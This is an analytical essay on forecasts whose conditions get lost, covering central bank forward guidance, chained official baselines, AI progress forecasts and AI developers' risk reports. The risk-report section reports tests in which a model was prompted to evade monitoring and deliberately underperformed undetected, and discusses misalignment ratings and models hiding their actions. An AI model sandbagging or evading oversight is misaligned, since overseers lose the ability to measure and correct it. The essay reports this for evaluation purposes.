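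In November 2020 the RBA cut the cash rate and its target for the three-year yield to 0.1%, and set stricter conditions for raising the cash rate. Inflation now had to be in the target range, not just forecast to reach it, which the bank said would require much faster wage growth and a tight labour market. Given the outlook, it did not expect to raise the rate for at least three years. From February 2021 it said instead that it did not expect the economy to meet the conditions before 2024.

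The Reserve Bank of Australia's date for raising interest rates was a conditional forecast. The bank's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* explains that it started from its central forecast for the economy, set out the conditions for a rise, and worked out when the forecast would meet them. If inflation rose faster than forecast, the date would move. Inflation did rise faster, and the bank raised the rate on May 3, 2022, at least 20 months before the earliest date it had given.

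Many people thought the bank had broken a promise, and the bank admits that its reputation suffered considerably. It says that the date was easier to remember than the conditions, and that repeating "2024" strongly anchored people's expectations to that year. Similarly, when the Governor said in March 2021, with many qualifications, that wage growth would probably have to exceed 3% for inflation to stay in the range, many commentators concluded that the bank had a target for wages.

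The bank's own actions and statements supported the public's reading, which was not simply a matter of forgetting the conditions. The bank was holding down the yield on a bond that matured in April 2024, and in March 2021 the Governor said that it was not considering dropping that target. A bank that seriously expected to raise rates in 2022 would hardly have done this. The bank also considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would "muddy" its message of support. Its statements covered the central forecast and worse outcomes, but not what would happen if the economy did better.

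The RBA case is strong evidence that a date can draw readers' attention away from the condition attached to it, but weaker evidence about how they read ordinary baselines. The RBA wanted people to rely on low rates because that was how the policy was meant to help the economy, whereas the IMF isn't trying to get people to rely on the oil price it assumes.

The bank's review also didn't include a survey of what borrowers had believed, and the mortgage figures don't reveal it. Fixed-rate loans peaked at almost 45% of new housing lending in 2021, but fixed rates were unusually far below variable ones at the time, so borrowers had reason to choose them whether or not they expected rates to rise early.

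### The Canadian version

In July 2020 the Bank of Canada said it would keep its rate at 0.25% until the economy had used up its spare capacity, so that inflation would stay at 2%. It gave no date at first. Governor Tiff Macklem told BNN Bloomberg that the bank had not tied its guidance to a calendar, but added, "I expect other forecasters will." He then said that the bank's charts implied at least two years at the lowest rate, and that the message was "pretty clear: interest rates are going to be very low for a long time".

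In October 2020 the bank added a projected date, which it moved as the outlook changed. *Extraordinary Forward Guidance in Canada During the Pandemic* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the wording of each statement.

| | Australia: expected first rise | Canada: expected end of spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2020 | Not for at least three years | 2023 |
| Early 2021 | 2024 at the earliest | Second half of 2022 (from April) |
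| October–November 2021 | Perhaps 2024, perhaps earlier | Middle quarters of 2022 |
| Actual first rise | May 2022 | March 2022 |

The Canadian date was much closer, but people still felt misled. Sutherland writes that the public and the media tended to hear a "take it to the bank" promise, while market participants understood that the commitment had limits. This account rests on Sutherland's judgement as a central bank economist rather than on a survey.

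In a review of its pandemic policies, the Bank of Canada (2025) admits that most of its communications repeated the condition, but some left it out to reach a wider audience and told Canadians they could be confident that interest rates would stay low for a long time. Journalists and financial advisers then simplified the message further.

The condition also covered only when the first rise might come, not how far rates would go afterwards, so a household with a large mortgage could have remembered it perfectly and still been unprepared. In January 2022 the Bank of Canada forecast that inflation would peak at 5.1%, but it reached 8.1% in June, and the bank eventually raised its rate to 5%. The bank suggests that Canadians minded the size and speed of these increases more than the date of the first one.

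*External Comments on the Review of the Bank of Canada's Exceptional Policy* (Hernández de Cos, Forbes and Tombe 2024) recommended that the bank give only conditional guidance and explain the conditions. The bank's governing council agreed in its response (Bank of Canada 2025) to stress the conditions in all future communications. Repetition may help, but the Australian statements had also repeated their conditions, and readers still focused on the date. The Reserve Bank of Australia cites research that found a high risk of the media and markets focusing on the date when guidance combines a date with a condition.

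### How traders use a published rate path

Traders have more reason than most readers to remember a forecast's conditions, because they lose money if a central bank changes its plans and they have not allowed for it. *Quantitative forward guidance through interest rate projections* (Hofmann and Xia, 2021) measured how traders responded when four central banks published new forecasts of their own interest rates.

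They first predicted each new path from the previous day's market path and the central bank's previous path, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted paths as the surprise. They then measured how far market rates moved in response.

| | New Zealand | Norway | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in market rates for each 1-point surprise | 0.12 points | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
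| Share of the change in market rates explained by surprises | 16% | 31% | 27% | 18% |
| Published measure of uncertainty | None | Range | Range | Spread of policymakers' views |

A one-point surprise in the path moved traders' expectations by at most a fifth of a point, whereas it would have moved them by about one point if they had taken the path as a promise. The reaction was also weaker for dates further ahead. The same was true in Sweden, where the reaction was about 0.5 points for the nearest quarters. These results count clearly against the view that every reader ignores the conditions.

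These results don't show that traders study the conditions. A trader could discount the path simply because earlier ones were wrong. The Swedish central bank's forecasts three years ahead were too high by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the market's own were too high by almost 2 points. The true reaction may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because Hofmann and Xia had to estimate the surprise, and errors in that estimate tend to make the measured reaction smaller.

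Their evidence on published ranges is mixed. In Sweden, a range one percentage point wider reduced the reaction by about 0.1 points, or half its usual size, as one would expect if traders give less weight to uncertain forecasts. But the effect was not statistically significant in Norway or the United States, and New Zealand had the weakest reaction of the four even though its central bank publishes no range.

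Traders also handled an explicit scenario well. In April 2022 the Swedish central bank showed how it might set rates if inflation turned out higher than in its main forecast. By June inflation was close to that scenario, but the bank published a different rate path. Witmer and Jain report that markets hardly reacted, perhaps because the bank had warned that its actual response might differ. This was a single episode, and traders had plenty of other news about inflation that spring.

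Rudebusch and Williams warned in 2008 that the public might mistake rate forecasts for "unconditional commitments" (cited in Frenkel, Jung and Rülke, 2021, *Testing for the rationality of central bank interest rate forecasts*). Hofmann and Xia reply that central banks' rate forecasts have often been far from the outcome without seriously harming the banks' credibility. The Australian case, which looks like a counterexample, involved a different kind of guidance. Australians heard the same year repeated for months, while New Zealand's central bank has published a new path every quarter for more than 20 years, so anyone who follows it has seen the path change many times.

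Strong guidance sometimes swayed traders during the pandemic. Australian markets began to price in some chance of a rate rise before 2024 around February 2021, while the RBA was still ruling one out in its central forecast. But in September 2021 the large dealers in US government bonds saw no chance that the Federal Reserve's rate would exceed 1.5% by the end of 2022, according to figures in the Bank of Canada review. The rate ended 2022 above 4%. The dealers probably knew that the Fed's guidance depended on inflation, but this didn't help them because they shared the Fed's view that inflation would fade.

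Professional forecasters may be easier to influence than market prices. Sutherland cites his own earlier estimate that central bank guidance had at least twice its usual influence on professional interest rate forecasts during periods of unusually strong guidance in Canada and Sweden. Campbell and Sharpe (2009) found that forecasters of American economic data stayed too close to the previous month's figures, but that bond yields reacted only to the unpredictable part of the forecast errors. Traders had evidently learned to correct for the forecasters' bias.

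### When one baseline becomes another's input

Officials are the most expert readers, and they can lose a condition without misunderstanding anything. Suppose one institution assumes a value x* for some variable x, such as a tax rate, and publishes the resulting forecast of z:

z* = E[z | x = x*]

A second institution needs a value for z, so it takes z* and publishes its own forecast of y:

E[y | z = z*]

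Its report lists z* among the assumptions and names the source. It need not mention x*, which is in somebody else's report. If both relations are straight lines, so that one unit of x adds b to z and one unit of z adds d to y, the second forecast differs from a best guess by:

d × b × (E[x] − x*)

A reader who wants to correct it has to find the first report, learn that x was fixed, and know both sensitivities.

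British fuel duty is a small example. The Bank of England's forecast uses the OBR's assumption that the duty will rise by 7.64 pence a litre in July 2027. With value added tax of 20%, drivers would pay about 9.2 pence more per litre. If fuel costs £1.90 a litre and makes up 3% of household spending, the increase adds about 0.15 percentage points to inflation. Someone who thinks the rise has only a 20% chance of happening should subtract about 0.12 points from the inflation forecast. The OBR publishes how a continued freeze in the duty would affect borrowing, but that figure doesn't help a pension fund that relies on the inflation forecast.

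An error of 0.12 points is trivial, but the conditions accumulate. If a forecast depends on baselines from three other institutions, and each baseline's assumptions have an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three sets hold is only 51%. Readers may not learn this from the final report, even if it describes its own assumptions carefully.

Researchers can also treat a scenario as evidence about the future, as Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy did when they used two IEA scenarios to judge whether RCP8.5 was realistic.

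Information can also be lost when a central bank bases its forecast on the interest rate path that markets expect, while markets base their expectations on the central bank's forecast. Goodhart had this circularity in mind when he called forecasting with the market path incestuous. Hofmann and Xia cite a warning by Morris and Shin that it makes market prices less informative, because the prices a central bank consults for an independent opinion may reflect its own. The weak market reactions in Hofmann and Xia's study suggest that the problem is limited.

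The same study shows how hard the circularity is to detect. The best prediction of a new Norges Bank path gave a weight of 0.75 to the previous day's market path and 0.25 to the bank's previous forecast. These figures would look much the same whether traders were good at guessing what Norges Bank would publish or Norges Bank was following traders' expectations.

The evidence on officials is mostly documentary. Published methods show which forecasts feed into others, but not whether the economists involved remember the original condition. They often do, since the OBR and the Bank of England both describe their fiscal assumptions at length. People who read only the last report in the chain are the most likely to miss the condition.

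## What forecasts of AI progress hold fixed

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide for themselves what to hold fixed. A budget office can take tax rates from current law, and a central bank can take interest rates from market prices. Someone forecasting when AI will be able to do most research has a few years of test scores to work from. Five assumptions are common, and forecasters don't always state them.

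| Assumption | Where it enters the forecast | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing | The growth rate of the inputs | Progress takes longer |
| Past trends continue | The slope of the fitted line | The date moves either way |
| Nobody deliberately slows AI down | A condition on the final date or probability | The event comes later or not at all |
| No war or shortage cuts off the supply of chips | Usually nowhere | Progress takes longer, and the published range gives no hint of it |
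| Success on tests carries over to real work | The test score that counts as reaching the milestone | The milestone is further away than the score suggests |

Slower growth in computing power delays a forecast milestone by an amount that is simple to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a milestone needs 1,000 times today's "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the milestone is three years away. If computing power only doubles each year, the milestone is 4.3 years away.

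Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in 2024 that companies could carry out training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, given limits on electricity, chip production, data and delays inside the hardware. Epoch AI was estimating what would be feasible and left open whether companies would pay for it. A forecaster who uses the full 10,000-fold increase is therefore also assuming that companies will invest enough to reach it.

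Forecasters who extend past trends also assume that the supply of AI chips won't be disrupted, an assumption that is easier to miss. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and no war has closed them since 2019, when the usual trend lines begin. A forecaster who bases a range of outcomes on how far past data fell from such a line therefore gives no weight to a blockade of Taiwan.

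### Task length and the doubling time

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

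If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for any longer horizon is:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table starts from that estimate and shows when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

| Assumed doubling time | One working month | One working year |
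|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

All three assumptions have supporters. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

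METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends the assumption of steady doubling. An exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons for describing past growth as exponential, but weaker reasons for expecting seven more doublings.

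The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

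Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that includes the easier range could overstate later progress, although horizons have grown faster since models passed that range.

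A change in the assumed doubling time has already moved a published forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. One reason for the earlier date was that the group had cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which in a simple extrapolation would by itself bring the date forward by about a year.

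By August the group had lost some confidence in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

### A forecast for 2027 that excludes a slowdown

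In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A company would choose such an AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update's next sentence gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, without repeating the condition.

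A reader who wants the overall probability has to bring the slowdown back in:

P(event) = P(no slowdown) × P(event if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(event if slowdown)

Suppose, as an invented example, that an event has a 60% chance of happening without a slowdown, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, so the event is no longer more likely than not. If a slowdown would reduce the event's chance to 20% instead of preventing it, the overall chance is 50%.

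The condition matters more here than in most economic forecasts because the forecasters don't want it to hold. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a forecast that alarmed enough people could help bring one about.

The group used several methods, and each holds something different fixed.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
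|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | The recent pace continues without speeding up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | The reports are accurate and growth is exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | No extra speed-up from automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on Epoch's index | Staff reports are accurate | December 2027 |
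| The same | No meaningful automation a year earlier | July 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the latest evidence | AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast | February 2027 |

The results are close together but not independent. Several depend on data about one company, Anthropic, and the full model's date depends on a single METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed "perhaps" 80% of the speed-up to AI. The group derived its figure of 1.7 from these estimates. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 1.2.

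Most of the simple methods make the forecast cautious by leaving out the possibility that each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Other assumptions may make it too bold, because a trend in results continues only if whatever drove it continues. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they had expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow.

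Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what would happen if computing power did not grow at all. Experiments need computing power, so extra AI researchers might soon be waiting for chips. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up without such a bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of the objection that a chip shortage would limit progress, but that the shortage could still appear later. Davidson therefore came to see early automation of AI research as much more likely, but continued acceleration afterwards as only moderately more likely.

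The group's earlier scenario shows how easily readers can miss the qualifications attached to a date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI could overtake humans during 2027. That was the group's most likely year, but its median dates were later, just as the Bank of England's most likely inflation figure can be lower than its average. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, MIRI, an AI safety organisation, predicted a backlash from readers who took the story's date as a firm prediction, and wished the scenario had dealt with this more prominently. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining the difference between its most likely year and its medians "to prevent misunderstandings".

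### A median that assumes arrival

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming the panel would agree by then, the median expert expected it to do so by 2050.

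The 2050 figure therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that it won't happen this century. Multiplying the expert medians gives only approximate overall chances, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
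| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Given an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That happens around 2057, so dropping the condition moves the median about seven years later. The institute states the condition in its text, but the heading above lists 2050 as the median forecast and leaves the condition out. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

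The gap between these answers and the AI Futures Project's is far too large for differences in conditions to explain. The institute's milestone, unlike the project's, covers every desk job and includes a cost limit. The survey also closed six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Conditions can help locate such disagreements if forecasters choose them openly. METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. Two people who give the same answer but different dates for AGI must disagree about when AI systems will achieve those results. If two people give different answers, they disagree about what the results would mean.

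### A sudden change in pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should track their models' log-perplexity, or "loss", after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Loss falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. With natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

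Anyone extending this trend has to decide whether the recent, faster decline in loss will continue. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the recent fall combines two years of delayed research with previously unused computing power. If so, the fall was a one-off, and the rate of decline should drop back once OpenAI has caught up. If OpenAI has instead found a lasting way to improve faster, loss will fall about seven times as much over the next year. A few data points aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

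A similar dispute affects the AI Futures forecast. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's speed-up came from reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems and get rewards for good answers. Anthropic's could have the same cause, which would mean AI researchers had little to do with it.

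This would be a serious objection to the group's full model, which depends on AI having caused the speed-up. It is a weaker objection to the simple extrapolation that gives July or September 2027, which assumes only that the new pace will last. But gw's account of the OpenAI data implies that the new pace of pretraining won't last.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss although they came out almost three years apart. A forecaster who relied only on loss would have predicted almost no progress in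 the years when reasoning models appeared.

### From tests to real work

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do any job for a day. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human completion times come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

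METR's latest tests include more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

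Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared test results with data from inside AI companies. The 80%-success time horizons that Naam inferred from test scores were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the ratio stayed at 33, horizons on real work would lag behind those on tests by five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct it.

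The direction of this finding is convincing, but the ratio is probably too high. One of Naam's inferred horizons is 26.7 hours, and METR considered its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The 80% success threshold also matters a great deal. If, at every length, more than a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, no model can reach 80%. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably around two or three hours. That is well below the test results but not negligible.

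### Official scenarios

Official bodies have mostly avoided choosing among these assumptions. In early 2026 the OECD set out four trajectories for AI to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible, gives none a probability and treats none as central. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the same four.

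Presenting four trajectories without probabilities avoids the false precision of a baseline, but readers must assign their own. Someone who gives each trajectory a 25% chance is assuming even odds that progress will slow or stop by 2030, which neither body has said. It is also unclear what "continues" would mean after the pace has changed, since doubling times of seven months and four months both continue a past trend.

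The IEA names a central case for data centres, although it declines to do so for oil. Its Base Case of April 2025 has their electricity use rising from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030 and 1,200 in 2035. Three other cases, with different assumptions about AI adoption, efficiency and obstacles such as slow grid connections, range from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours in 2035. The IEA gives no probabilities, but readers are likely to treat 1,200 as the expected figure because it is called the "Base Case" and lies exactly halfway between the extremes. All four cases are also a better guide to electricity use than to AI ability, because more efficient models could do more with the same power.

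### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of AI progress have missed in both directions.

| Forecast | Date made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt: a very fast path could reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | Early 2025 | GPT-5 reached about 2.3 hours |
| *AI 2027*: measurable progress during 2025 | April 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% |
| Cotra: median of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 12 hours by February |
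| Forecasting Research Institute experts: 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| AI Futures model: under 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7 times by November | August 2026 | An estimated 1.7 times |

A wrong assumption about doubling time explains much of the third miss. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) started from a time horizon of about five hours and a doubling time of a little over six months, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Doubling every four months would have given about 48 hours. By March, Cotra had raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

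The survey experts seem to have made a similar assumption. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and reaching 3.4 hours by December would require doubling about every seven months, the old long-run rate. METR published its result for Anthropic's Mythos model 18 days later. Even at the seven-month rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the same experts gave a median date of 2030, so they evidently expected the trend to slow.

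The forecast of very fast progress in 2025 failed for a different reason. Its main premise was that developers would greatly scale up reinforcement learning, and ryan_greenblatt reports that they did. Progress was faster than before, but the very large jump inferred from that premise did not happen, so this was model error.

The shortfall against *AI 2027* is harder to classify, because comparing predicted and actual scores doesn't show which inputs were wrong. Whether there is a shortfall also depends on the measure. Scores were behind the scenario in July, but if METR's estimate is right, AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of it by November 2026.

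The August forecast had the largest error, although none of the five usual assumptions had failed. Lifland and colleagues look for the cause in the model's parameters and structure, and describe their analysis as highly preliminary. But if nostalgebraist is right about what caused Anthropic's speed-up, the model may have been less wrong than its makers think. They checked it against an estimate that depends on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

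## What AI developers' risk reports hold fixed

Forecasts of AI progress are about future models, but AI developers also assess the dangers of models they have already built. They publish these assessments in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its test results and its safeguards, which limit what the model will do or who can use it. A risk report covers all of a company's important models and rates the danger they pose. Both follow the company's safety framework, which sets rules about which abilities to test for and what to do when a model has them.

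AI developers usually conclude in these reports that the risk of catastrophe is low. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it based its judgment of the risk on its models' abilities and "the measures we have in place". That judgment is conditional on those measures. As with forecasts that assume no slowdown, a reader who wants the overall risk has to allow for the chance that the condition fails.

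Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% if the safeguards work and 0.2% if they don't. For a company that is 90% sure its safeguards work, the overall yearly risk is 0.029%, almost three times the risk if they work.

Risk reports do allow for some failures. For its August 2026 report, Anthropic split the risk of misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, into several parts. Each part is a probability multiplied by the expected harm and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards would miss. But a company can estimate that fraction only for the safeguards and weaknesses it has thought of.

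### The conditions behind a rating

A risk rating covers particular models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of the February report, limits its claims to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, which excludes Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic assessed separately that April. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Three days later, the company narrowed some statements about future risks to failures like those it had already found in Mythos Preview.

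Ratings also depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) to attack a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can also miss abilities through carelessness. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing, though it thought a large underestimate was unlikely (Anthropic 2026).

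A model may also underperform on purpose during testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, and it managed to underperform without being detected. Because OpenAI had told it to do this, the result is evidence about the model's capabilities rather than its normal behavior.

The tools a model can use matter as much as the model. OpenAI writes that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Four weeks after publishing Astra's card, the company added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

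Developers publish some results with safeguards on and others with them off. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to malicious prompts without the extra filters it uses in its products, so those results describe only one layer of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable has additional ones in biology and cybersecurity. The benchmark scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* were measured with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. A low score on a dangerous task could therefore mean that the model can't do it or that a filter stopped it.

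Companies also make assumptions about who will use their models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers would have access to advanced cybersecurity work at first. A risk estimate for that group would not apply to the general public, or to someone who had stolen a tester's password.

Finally, risk ratings become outdated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, requires a risk report every three to six months, and the information in it may be 30 days old on publication. Just before a new report, readers could therefore be relying on information that is seven months old. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it more than triples in that time. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, also criticizes the schedule for not matching model releases, but concedes that other documents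 may fill the gaps. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, though it decides what counts as significant.

Google DeepMind allows more directly for the time between tests. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability, to warn that a model could reach that level before the next tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind said that the model had not reached the dangerous level but that revised versions might reach it in the next few months.

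The table compares what the three companies disclose. "Implied" means the conclusion depends on the condition, but the company does not state it.

| | Anthropic: policy and August 2026 risk report | OpenAI: Astra card and April 2025 framework | Google DeepMind: February 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Stated: released models and the riskiest internal ones on July 15 | Stated, with later products in appendices | Stated: its most powerful models |
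| Testing effort | Stated in general terms | Stated for some tests, such as the number of attacks | Implied |
| Tools | Implied | Stated | Stated: testers add supporting software |
| Safeguards | Stated | Stated, and off in many tests | Stated |
| Users | Stated for weapons | Stated for cybersecurity | Implied |
| Rival models | Stated | Stated in the framework | Stated |
| Time | Stated: 3–6 months | Implied | Stated: until the next tests |
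| Probabilities | For the steps to a new biological weapon | Pass rates on tests | None |
| What triggers a new assessment | The schedule, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | A new frontier model, or a major change in how people can use an old one | Regular testing |

### Numbers and words for risk

Anthropic gives its most explicit probabilities for a scenario in which a state or other well-funded group develops a new biological weapon. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, lists them as a 1–10% chance that a given group tries, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident.

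Multiplying these probabilities gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups. With thirty groups, the overall risk would be roughly three times as high. Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier steps, because a government that tries hard to build a weapon is probably more likely both to succeed and to use it.

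These are probabilities of steps towards a catastrophe. Readers still don't learn how likely the assumptions behind the rating are to hold, such as the assumption that a filter is running everywhere Anthropic thinks it is.

Anthropic rates misalignment risk in words rather than numbers. Its *2025 pilot risk report* called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and its *Sabotage Risk Report* reached much the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in its April update, then raised it to "low" in August. As thezvi points out, these terms seem to have no strict definition. The risk could therefore have doubled several times before August without changing the rating, or barely changed when the rating rose.

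The risk ratings also cover less than they seem to. Anthropic analysed misalignment that arises naturally in training, and argued separately that the risk of someone deliberately engineering it was low. It wrote that its evidence on natural misalignment "likely still" supported a rating of "very low". But the combined risk can't be smaller than either part, so it was at least "low" whatever the evidence on natural misalignment.

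Much of that evidence rests on the claim that current models are poor at hiding what they are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The argument's eight numbered claims are therefore not all independent, so a verbal rating without a range looks more secure than it is.

### The case for marginal risk

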